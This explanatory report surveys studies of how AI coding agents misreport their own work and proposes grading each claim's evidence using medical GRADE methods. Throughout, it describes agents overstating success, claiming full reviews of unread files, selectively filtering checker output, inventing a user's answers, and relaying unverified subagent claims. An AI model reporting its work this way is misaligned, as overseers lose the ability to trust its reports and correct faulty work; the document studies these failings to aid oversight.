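# Grading the evidence behind AI agents' claims about their own work

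## What does an AI agent claim about its own work, and what can be checked?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions. It opens and edits files, runs commands, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as one that plans and acts on its own, with tools, to reach a user's goal. The definition excludes programs that only complete a line of code as a person types it. Agents now do many kinds of work, but most of what follows concerns agents that write software, because programmers adopted them early and their sessions leave unusually full records.

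A session with a coding agent looks much like a chat. A person types a request, and the agent answers with text and tool calls. A tool call instructs other software to do something, such as open a file or run a program, and the output comes back to the agent as text. The transcript records these messages, tool calls and outputs in order. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 such sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to log them. The sessions contain about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or nearly nine tool calls per prompt.

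When the agent stops, it usually writes a work report, its account of what it did and achieved. The overseer is whoever decides whether to accept the work, often a person, though it may be another agent. In 48% of the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the main agent handed at least one task to a subagent.

Agents' work reports often refer to tests, commits and automated builds. A test is a short program that runs a piece of the code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one, so a pass covers only the behaviour that the test exercises. A commit is a saved version of the code with a unique ID that identifies the exact changes, who made them and when (GitHub, *Commits*). An automated build system assembles the program from its source code and tests it without anyone having to start the process, usually after every commit to the shared code (Microsoft,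 *What is continuous integration*).

### The missing database tables

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case from the SWE-chat collection. A user told an agent that a program kept failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before the other parts of the program query them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

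The agent looked at its routine again only when the user objected. The routine discarded every chunk of SQL, the language programs use to give a database instructions, because each chunk began with a comment, a note for human readers, so it had no instructions left to carry out.

The agent had changed the code, as anyone could have confirmed from the saved files, so its report was not a fabrication. But the agent was wrong about the effect of the change, and the user discovered the error by trying the program.

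### Five kinds of claim

A claim is one checkable statement within a work report, and a single sentence can hold several. "I fixed the crash, which came from a bad date format, and all 256 tests pass" states an outcome, a cause and an observation, and implies an action, that the agent ran the tests. Checking each one requires different records.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
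| Action | "I ran the tests" | The command and its output in the transcript |
| Observation | "All 256 passed" | The full output of that command, and the version of the code it ran on |
| Outcome | "The bug is fixed" | A trial of the program under the conditions in which it used to fail |
| Coverage | "I read every file" | A list of the files, set against a record of what the agent opened |
| Cause | "The crash came from X" | A comparison that changes X and leaves everything else alone |

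Action claims are mostly easy to check, but they can still be false. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip, a small pop-up explanation, at seven places in a program. At one of them, a button on a chart, it had only loaded the tooltip's code and never added the tooltip to the button.

Problems with observations often arise because the agent has looked at only part of the output. Another agent ran a code checker, filtered the output down to a line showing that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean." But the checker can print that line even when it finds errors, so the line showed that the check had run, not whether the code had passed. A later run found an error.

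A claim about an outcome covers more than any single record can show. In a third case, the agent rebuilt a plugin, an add-on to a larger program, and started it in 19 milliseconds with a mock client, a stand-in for the real services. It then assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung when the user tried it right away. Whether an outcome was achieved also depends on what the user asked for. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had completed every step it described, but it had uploaded the work to a different place from the one the user needed.

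To check a coverage claim such as "I read every file", an overseer first has to decide what counts as reading a file. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files and then checked the transcripts for what the agents had opened. They used a lenient rule that counted a file as touched if a tool showed the agent at least one line that occurs nowhere else in the collection. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% took in less than half of the lines. An agent's claim to have read every file may therefore be true under a loose definition of "read" and false under a strict one.

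Claims about causes are probably the hardest to settle, since a repair can work for reasons other than the one the agent gives. In an audio program that produced no sound, a subagent suggested that one component might not be receiving the signal. The main agent's final report stated as fact that the component's output carries no audio. The agent had successfully built a replacement, but that did not show that the original component was at fault. The program later produced sound when a whole chain of components was bypassed, but this did not isolate the one the agent had blamed.

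### Truth, support and honesty

The agent's claim that the database tables existed raises three questions: whether the tables existed, which is about the database; whether the agent had grounds for the claim, which is about its records; and whether it believed the claim, which is about the agent. People readily confuse these questions, and the word "lying" makes them easier to confuse.

An agent's claim can be true even when no evidence supports it. For example, an agent may write "the tests pass" without having run them and turn out to be right. Yang and colleagues warn that a gap in support does not by itself make a claim false. A claim may also look well supported but be false, because the log behind it can contain a mistake or a forgery.

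People can disagree about how much inference to allow when deciding whether evidence supports a claim. One agent reported that an installation command had generated a certain file. The transcript showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command, which normally creates the file, succeeded, but nobody checked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim, while an automated checker that Yang and colleagues built flagged it because there was no direct observation of the file. Both positions are defensible, and a grading scheme has to choose between them in advance.

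*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of honesty. It defines accuracy as whether a model's belief matches the truth, and honesty as whether the model's statement matches its belief. A model lies when it says something that conflicts with its belief in order to make someone else accept the statement. Whether language models believe anything in the human sense remains contested, so the researchers ask the model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then check whether the model contradicts that answer when a prompt gives it a reason to.

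This works for settled public facts such as a country's poverty rate. It is much harder to apply to a work report, because the overseer would need to know what the agent believed about the particular code when it wrote the sentence, and asking later does not reveal that. In the database case, the agent conceded the error, but it found the fault by re-reading its routine after the complaint, so the concession is not evidence that it had known all along.

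Smyth and colleagues avoid the difficulty by leaving intent out. They ask whether the agent did the work it reported, which can be checked in the transcript. This seems the right place to start for an overseer who has to accept or return the work. Honesty still matters, since an agent that deceives on purpose may also tamper with the evidence, but an overseer can judge whether the evidence supports a claim without first working out what the agent was thinking.

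### Supported, contradicted or undecided

The verdicts on a claim come from auditing. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapt the conditions that auditors set before accepting a job to claims that firms make about the agents they run, such as "a person approves every external email". Before anyone looks at the evidence, the parties must fix the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" can't be audited as it stands because it specifies none of these. The same requirement applies, with little change, to an agent's claims about its own work. To check "the tests pass", an overseer must know which tests were run, on which commit, and whose log shows the result.

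A claim is supported if the records show it is true, contradicted if they show it is false, and undecided if they show neither. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical firm that requires a person to approve certain emails before the agent sends them. One such email appears in the mail system's log, but the approval log, which is complete for that period, contains no approval for it. That contradicts the claim that every email had approval. A second email also has no recorded approval, but the firm has lost the approval log for that hour. Someone may have approved this email, so its approval is undecided, and an auditor would be wrong to report a violation.

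Zhao and colleagues prove that even a cleverer auditor would need the third verdict, "undecided". Suppose that two possible histories would leave exactly the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. Any rule that uses only those records must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" in the other, so a rule that never errs must return "undecided". Bug fixes often fit this pattern. If the transcript contains an edit but no test of the edited program, it may look the same whether or not the edit worked.

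The agent's claim that the database tables would exist was in roughly that position when the agent made it, because the edit alone did not settle it. A reader who went through the routine line by line could have seen that it discarded its instructions, and the restart then gave everyone evidence that contradicted the claim. A verdict on a claim depends on the evidence available, so it can change when more evidence is added.

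A sweeping claim is also much easier to contradict than to support. One unopened file disproves "I read every file", but supporting the claim requires a record that would reveal any unopened file. If an agent could have left an action out of its own log, the action's absence from that log proves little, so the overseer needs a record that the agent did not write and could not alter.

An undecided claim may still be an overclaim, meaning that it goes beyond what the agent's own records show. Before the user tried the plugin, nobody knew whether it would start, but the agent's assurance already went beyond its evidence, a 19-millisecond test with a stand-in. Yang and colleagues count such claims as unfaithful, along with plainly false ones. Smyth and colleagues use "overclaim" only for a report that the agent's own transcript contradicts, so the two groups' figures are not directly comparable.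 Some claims remain undecided even after a user disputes them. Yang and colleagues gathered 395 claims that the agent withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. For 56 of these, the surviving records still did not establish the relevant state of the work.

### Reports and absent overseers

Agents' claims about their work matter more because overseers mostly do not watch the work as it happens. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they rarely followed an agent in real time. Afterwards, many skimmed the agent's summary of changes or took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. There were exceptions, including one developer who read and approved every line. The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 worked for one company, but as practised users they had more reason than most to know what agents get wrong.

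Claude Code used to ask users to approve individual actions, and they approved 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also inserted one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, who stopped it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for an automated check. The testers were not working on their own code, and Anthropic had a product change to justify, but the result suggests that approving actions one by one was already weak oversight. In August 2026 the company made the automated check the default for most subscribers. The check looks for harmful actions, so an agent can pass it at every step and still misdescribe what it achieved.

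Agents are also writing more of the code. In the SWE-chat collection, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions. Only a small minority of the problems they found had a visible resolution, and in 91.49% of those the developer had to object first. They doubt that developers can keep up with continuous review as agents take on longer tasks in the background. A mistaken report can also mislead a person or agent who resumes the work later. Yang and colleagues point out that whoever does so is likely to read the report without retracing the actions behind it.

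An overseer can read an agent's report and decide based on their overall impression. Alternatively, they can grade each claim separately by finding the relevant records and using rules fixed beforehand to rate, on an ordered scale, how strongly those records support the claim. People in medicine and law have long had to judge evidence they did not see being produced. Would grades based on their methods help an overseer distinguish well-supported claims from the rest better than reading the report unaided?

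No published trial appears to have tested a medical or legal scheme in that way on agents' reports of finished work. The nearest evidence is a comparison by Yang and colleagues of two automated checkers, both using the model GPT-6 Astra, on the same reports and transcripts. One worked through checks based on a catalogue of known reporting errors, and the other was only asked to find unfaithful claims. The first caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims and the second 59.71%, and the first also raised a smaller proportion of false alarms. This suggests that structured checking helps, but the first checker also had to give evidence and reasons in a set form, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the catalogue. It also does not show whether a person who saw the results would have made a better decision.

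## How often are agents' claims unsupported, and in what ways?

Published estimates range from under 2% to over 80%. They differ mostly because researchers counted different things, so each figure makes sense only alongside its definition.

### Ordinary coding sessions

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct estimate for everyday work. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat and took one work report from each session that had one. They excluded 32 reports that were out of scope or that they could not classify, which left 435. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool outputs that came before it, and another checked the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond them, but not just because a test was missing.

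By that standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, 100 contained more than one, and 57 contained three or more. The error rates that Yang and colleagues publish for their automated checkers imply that only about a fifth of the 2,356 claims in that comparison were unfaithful. A whole report is therefore less likely to be entirely faithful than a single claim in it.

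Yang and colleagues do not offer 37.24% as an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They took one report per session, regardless of how many it had, and excluded claims they could not settle from the unfaithful count. The programmers in the collection also chose to log their work in public, so they may not be typical.

Another group of researchers, working partly from the same collection, used an AI judge to screen 8,600 sessions for "overselling", meaning that the agent gave the user a more favorable account than its own records supported. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions, a far lower number. Overselling counted as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going live. If the transcript left the severity unclear, the judge had to answer "not severe", and a second model then tried to argue against every severe verdict.

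Their examples show how strict that standard is. In one severe case, an agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen blank answers. The agent made up sixteen choices and saved them as the user's decisions. In a case they did not count as severe, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. Yang and colleagues' definition would probably cover both cases, so the 37% and 1.8% figures do not conflict.

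In their 20,574 sessions, Tang and colleagues identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,600, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by declaring success too early. Even if each of those had occurred in a different session, fewer than 18% of sessions would contain one. The true number of false reports must be higher, because the method misses any that the developer didn't notice or fixed without comment.

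### How reports go wrong

Yang and colleagues used a separate sample to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. It consisted of claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a challenge, all taken from complaints that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 of these claims into four categories, with a few claims in more than one.

| Category | Claims | Example |
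|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place", when two controls on the page still lacked the requested menu |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | A list of six items grew by four, and the agent reported fourteen |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent said that a program prints no closing message in a trial run, and the user produced a trial run that printed it |
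| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | "Deployed and healthy", when the health check had examined the previous version |

Overstated success takes several forms. In 110 claims, the agent had left out a required part of the work. In 71, the program failed under a condition it was supposed to handle. For example, one agent raised the default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page requested 100 results each time, so the new default never applied. In 56 claims, the agent treated a genuine intermediate step as proof that the whole thing worked, as in the case of the missing database tables.

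The agent that passed 225 tests and reported "Done" had not updated the user's pull request, as the task required. A pull request is a proposal to add a set of changes to a shared project. This one drew its changes from a branch, or separate line of work, in a contributor's own copy of the project, but the agent uploaded its work to a new branch in the main project. After the user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts, the agent tried again with the branch name it expected, which changed nothing. It then discovered that the work belonged in the contributor's copy.

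All 225 test results were real, but none of them showed where the work went. An overseer who graded the claim by the number of passing tests would have given it a high mark. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern across their cases, where false claims often appeared alongside genuine edits and successful checks. An overseer therefore has to check both that the evidence exists and that it supports the particular claim being graded.

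The 69.3% figure covers only errors that users noticed and agents conceded. A user who tries a program will soon find out if it does not work, but may never learn that the agent gave the wrong cause for a bug it fixed. So overstated success could well make up less than 69.3% of all unfaithful claims.

After a user challenged a claim, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer than the rest. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was presumably with the broken software rather than the agent's report.

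### When the work is incomplete

Ordinary sessions mix finished and unfinished work, and an agent that has finished has little to overstate. Smyth and colleagues studied what agents report when they have not done everything the user asked. They built five review tasks. One was to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, another was to vet a collection of mathematical proofs, and three were to examine code for problems. They ran each of twelve models 20 times per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

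The files in each task fitted within every model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so every agent had room to read them all. The instructions also asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their review, so an agent that had skipped some files could have been honest by saying so.

In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even under the lenient one-line rule. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs it claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, for a combined rate of 80.4%. This rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

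Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each task, and runs that skipped files missed more of them. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. This is mostly because agents cannot report what they have not read. They reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, and 1.8% of the rest. Runs that admitted that their review was incomplete missed the most, 76.8%, so the false claims did not make the reviews worse, but they left users without a warning to look again.

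Smyth and colleagues also tested whether sharing the work among subagents helps. In 1,200 further runs with six models, they told the main agent either to delegate substantial parts of the review or to do everything itself. Delegation increased the share of runs that touched every file. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, misleading reports became more common for the Claude models and no less common for the GPT models. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the incomplete delegated reviews did not disclose the gap.

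Delegation also changed which reviews ended up incomplete, so the two sets of incomplete runs are not strictly comparable. Still, one plausible reason delegation would not make reports more honest is that a main agent may pass on a subagent's false claim without having seen the evidence against it. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

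These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying their figures to agents' work in general.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. After each conversation, a program checks whether the company's records are correct. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of those failures (35.6%), the agent said in its last message that it had completed the task, such as issuing a refund. This share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

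The rate of false success claims also varied with the setting. When agents failed, they claimed success 45% of the time for the simulated airline and nearly half the time for the retailer, but only 3% of the time for the telecom company. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of things independently. Advani suggests that such a check may suppress false claims, but treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one setting with 15 false claims. If it holds, independent records would make false claims rarer as well as expose them.

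Advani found a higher rate in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for things like email and payments. The agent can record "success" or "fail" in a database when it stops, so nobody has to interpret its wording. The agent recorded success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%). The models were older, such as GPT-4o. The figure covers only part of the benchmark because Advani left out runs that recorded no result and agent designs that recorded success every time they finished.

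### Completion without a check

An agent can also call work done without having checked it. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) measured how often this happened in 45 sessions from Khan's own computer. The agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files. For 186 of these items (57.8%), they made no check between editing and marking the item complete.

Many of those items may still have been finished, since a claim can be true without support. An overseer who saw only the to-do list could not have told the 186 items the agent had not checked from the 136 it had.

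The result also depends on what counts as a check. Khan and K S wrote rules for recognising checks, and under the first version 65.2% of to-dos counted as unchecked. Khan then read samples of the sessions and found checks that the rules had missed, such as short commands to see whether a changed program would load. Adding these and others, such as opening a changed page in a browser, lowered the share to 57.8%.

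The change was larger for a related measure, the share of code-editing episodes that ended with no check after the last edit. (An episode is the work between one human message and the next.) This share fell from 42.1% to 25.1%, and correcting for the remaining errors in the rules lowered it to 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. Only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests, and agents more often just ran whatever they had changed. A grading scheme that counted only formal tests as checks would therefore treat much checked work as unchecked. The sessions all came from one developer, so it is unknown how far these results apply to others.

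### Why the rates differ

| Source | What was counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of 8,600 sessions | Severe overselling | Sessions | 1.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreports of the agent's own work | Episodes of developer pushback | 22.58% |
| Advani | False claims of success | Failed customer-service runs | 35.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | Work reports | 37.24% |
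| Khan and K S | No check before completion | To-dos completed after an edit | 57.8% |
| Advani | False records of success | Failed app runs with a recorded result | 75.8% |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claims of a full review, or silence about a gap | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |

The rate of false or misleading reports can change substantially depending on whether it is calculated over unsuccessful runs or all runs. In Smyth and colleagues' study, the same misleading reports amount to 80.4% of incomplete runs and 54.6% of all runs. Advani counted 616 false claims, which amount to 35.6% of failed customer-service runs but only 6.2% of all customer-service runs, because the agents usually succeeded. Both rates are valid, but the first applies once the work is known to have fallen short, and the second applies before the outcome is known.

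The definition can change which model looks best. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a full review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs in Smyth and colleagues' study, the lowest rate of the twelve models. But it failed to mention the gap in another 65.9%, and when both are counted, four models did better.

The figures also depend on how the researchers chose their material. Yang and colleagues sampled ordinary sessions at random, Tang and colleagues studied only cases in which a developer complained, and Smyth and colleagues designed tasks that would test an agent's thoroughness. There is no single rate at which agents make unsupported claims, and averaging these figures would not produce one. An overseer needs the figure closest to the decision at hand. For someone about to accept an ordinary coding report with no other information, that is probably Yang and colleagues' 37%. For someone who already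 knows that a long review skipped some files, the 80% figure is a better guide to whether the report will mention the skipped files.

### Do newer models do better?

AI companies have begun to measure the problem themselves. Anthropic publishes reports called system cards on its new models' abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, the cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

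Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models were less likely to mislead once they had left a file review incomplete. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic described in July 2026 as its most capable general-access model, falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of 100 review runs, or 73.6% of those it left incomplete. Their delegation experiment gave a similar result.

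Honesty does not necessarily improve with each release. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained models to admit failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, but their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to state things it knows to be false. This is a different failing from a false completion report.

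In records of everyday use, Tang and colleagues found that problems overall became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, while inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them. These two trends don't show whether inaccurate self-reports became more or less common. The increase in their share was also not statistically significant when the researchers analyzed code-editor and command-line sessions separately.

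More capable models may mislead less often only because they finish more of the work. In Smyth and colleagues' main test, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of its 100 review runs and the less capable Sonnet 5 in 62. Each admitted to a gap in 13 runs. The whole difference arose because Fable 5 touched every file in 47 runs and Sonnet 5 in 25.

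## How does medicine grade evidence, and which parts carry over to an agent's work?

Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of ordinary coding reports, but that figure doesn't help an overseer pick out the bad claims. Doctors have a similar problem when judging treatments, because they depend on studies that other people ran and that vary widely in quality. Medical bodies first dealt with this by ranking evidence according to the design of the study that produced it.

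Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, ranked at or near the top. Cohort studies, which follow people who happened to take the treatment and people who didn't, ranked below them, as did case-control studies, which start from people with and without a disease and look back at what they took. Reports on patients with no comparison group ranked lower still, and expert opinion usually came last. The order makes sense because people who choose a treatment may be healthier or richer than those who don't, and random allocation tends to even out such differences, including the ones nobody measured.

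But a trial keeps its place on the ladder even if it was badly run or studied the wrong patients. Study-design labels are also unreliable. Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis (2023), in *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, point out that even trained methodologists often disagree about a study's design. A label such as "cohort" also leaves out the features that expose a particular study to bias, so it can't determine where that study belongs on the ladder.

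An overseer could easily rank evidence about agents' work in the same way, with passing tests at the top and the agent's word at the bottom. But the agent that passed 225 tests would have scored very well under that ranking, even though it uploaded its work to the wrong place.

### How a GRADE rating works

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) keeps study design as a starting point. Reviewers then move the evidence up or down for stated reasons and rate its certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. The current short form is Core GRADE, a series of seven papers from 2025 led by Gordon Guyatt, a methodologist at McMaster University.

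A GRADE rating starts with a question that has four parts: the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome (Guyatt 2025, *Core GRADE 1*). Each important outcome then gets its own rating, which is one of the criteria in the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. A single trial can therefore provide strong evidence on one outcome and weak evidence on another. For example, knowing who received the drug may affect how staff assess a patient's pain, but is unlikely to affect whether they record that the patient died. Similarly, one test run may support one claim in an agent's work report well and another badly.

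Reviewers also have to specify which claim they are rating. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia. The pooled trials found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies) of 6 to 52 fewer. The whole interval is above zero, so reviewers don't lower the rating for the claim that the drugs prevent some deaths. They do lower it for the larger claim that the drugs prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, because part of the interval is below 10, even though the data are the same. Similarly, an agent that says "the bug is fixed" is making a larger claim than one that says "the tests pass".

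In GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low certainty. Either rating can be lowered for five reasons. The right-hand column below gives a counterpart to each reason in an agent's work. These counterparts are analogies and are not part of GRADE.

| Reason to lower the rating | In medical evidence | In an agent's work |
|---|---|---|
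| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran the studies | The agent wrote, ran or selected its own check |
| Indirectness | The studies answer a different question | The check covered a stand-in or another version |
| Inconsistency | Results differ between studies for no known reason | Results change from run to run |
| Imprecision | Too few patients or events | Too few runs or cases |
| Publication bias | Unfavourable studies never appear | Failed runs are missing from the report |

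The Working Group also lists three reasons to raise a rating, and Core GRADE keeps two of them: a large effect and a dose-response gradient, meaning that more of the treatment produces more of the effect. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows reviewers to raise sound non-randomised evidence by one level if a treatment at least roughly doubles or halves a risk, and by two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which justifies one level. A dose-response gradient can mislead if something else explains it. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause.

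The third reason on the older list applies when the likely bias would have worked against the result. Core GRADE uses similar reasoning to decide against lowering a rating. In trials that added primaquine to a malaria treatment, doctors knew who was taking it and so would have been quicker to blame it for any symptoms. The trials still found no increase in side effects, which that bias can't explain.

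The last step, from evidence to recommendation, is a separate judgment. According to HIFA's *BMJ* (2025), a health information network's post on the final two papers, high or moderate certainty typically supports a strong recommendation, but the benefits must also clearly outweigh the harms, and patients' values count. So a treatment can have excellent evidence and still not be worth taking. An overseer likewise has to judge how well the records support a claim separately from whether to accept the work.

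### Who ran the check

Medical reviewers judge risk of bias by factors such as whether treatment was assigned at random, whether patients and assessors knew who got it, and how many people dropped out. The obvious counterpart for an agent is its control over the check on its own work. An agent that misunderstands a requirement may build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the test, and the test will then pass. The agent that filtered a code checker's output and reported "All clean" had a related problem, which in medicine would be selective reporting within a study. Core GRADE treats that as risk of bias.

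A missing safeguard does not always matter. Reviewers who use ROBUST-RCT, a recent checklist for randomised trials, first ask whether a safeguard was missing, then whether its absence is likely to have distorted the result. In a trial of newborns, for instance, failing to blind the patients is unlikely to matter, because babies can't be influenced by knowing which treatment they received. An overseer could make the same distinction for an agent's work. If the user wrote the tests and the transcript holds the complete output, it probably matters little that the agent ran them.

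Core GRADE also has a rule for mixed evidence. When studies at low risk of bias carry an appreciable share of the weight, reviewers compare their results with those of the riskier studies. If the results agree, reviewers use all the studies and don't lower the rating. If not, they use only the studies at low risk of bias. In one review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, three trials at low risk of bias found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by one day, and six riskier trials found 4.4 days, so the reviewers used the one-day estimate. On the same principle, an overseer who has both the user's tests and the agent's tests should check whether they agree before giving the agent's any weight.

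### A stand-in and an old version

Indirectness is probably the most useful idea in GRADE for this purpose, because it applies even to genuine evidence. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a mismatch between the question that matters and the best evidence available. A common source is the surrogate outcome, which is easier to measure than the outcome patients care about. For example, researchers comparing two procedures for a narrowed heart valve wanted to know about long-term symptoms, but the trials had measured the area of the valve opening at 30 months. Reviewers lowered the evidence's rating because they had to infer the symptoms from the valve area.

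The plugin in Yang and colleagues' study that passed a 19-millisecond test and then hung is a similar case. The user wanted it to start inside OpenCode, the program it belonged to, but the agent had started it alone, with a mock client in place of OpenCode's real services. The test result was valid, but it was good evidence for a smaller claim. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported only that the plugin started alone with a mock client, and added that startup in OpenCode still had to be checked.

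In another of their cases, an agent uploaded a fix for a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy." A health check had passed, but its result listed an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started.

Trials in 2020 and 2021 found that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from Covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. When the omicron variants emerged, laboratory tests showed that the drugs neutralised them much less well, and nobody had run trials in patients infected with those variants. The guideline panel decided that the original trials now provided only very indirect evidence about such patients, and it strongly recommended against the drugs.

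The panel had to reason from laboratory work about whether the old results still applied. An overseer can check in seconds by comparing the commit in the health result with the commit that contains the fix. A mismatch is also more damaging in software. A healthy old version is almost no evidence of whether the new one will run, so lowering the grade by a level or two, as GRADE users do, would be too generous.

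Guyatt and colleagues advise reviewers to judge how likely a mismatch is to change the result, since not every mismatch justifies a lower grade. Differences between patients, such as age, seldom alter a treatment's relative effect, but improvements in a surrogate outcome often fail to benefit patients. When an agent tests a plugin, using a slightly different computer may be like studying slightly older patients, while using a mock client in place of the services the plugin has to work with is much more like measuring a surrogate outcome.

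### Variable, scarce and missing results

*Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) uses "inconsistency" to mean variation between studies that nobody can explain. When reviewers find a credible explanation, they split the evidence and rate each group separately. Similarly, if a test passes on Linux but fails on Windows, an overseer could accept the agent's claim for Linux only.

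But the explanation has to be credible. Guyatt and colleagues want reviewers to write down their hypotheses in advance, ideally no more than three, and predict the direction of each. In one review of patients with both HIV and tuberculosis, the reviewers predicted that early HIV treatment would do worse in those with few CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. The results leaned the other way, though not clearly enough to exclude chance. Similarly, an agent that blames a slow network for one failure in five runs has a hypothesis it still has to test.

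AI researchers often don't look for such variation. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of AI systems that choose which component, model or agent should handle a task, and appraised them for risk of bias much as a medical reviewer would. Only 25% of the empirical papers reported how results varied when researchers repeated an experiment with different random seeds (the numbers that set a program's random choices). Among comparisons of systems that divide tasks between agents, 48% were at high risk of bias, against 38% overall. The review shows that medical-style appraisal is workable outside medicine, though it rated published research and not agents' reports.

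Imprecision is the easiest of the five to put into numbers. If each run of a program independently fails with probability *p*, the probability of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. The limit is 26% after 10 straight passes and 3% after 100. An overseer who wants reasonable assurance that the program fails less than one time in 20 needs 59 passes in a row. As with the pneumonia trials, the evidence required depends on the size of the claim.

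Running a test more times helps only if chance affects the result. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But if a table's key already combined several columns, the code stopped before it reached the indexes. Repeating the two tests would not have exposed this fault. The evidence was weak because it was indirect, not because there were too few runs: the tests left out a condition that the claim included.

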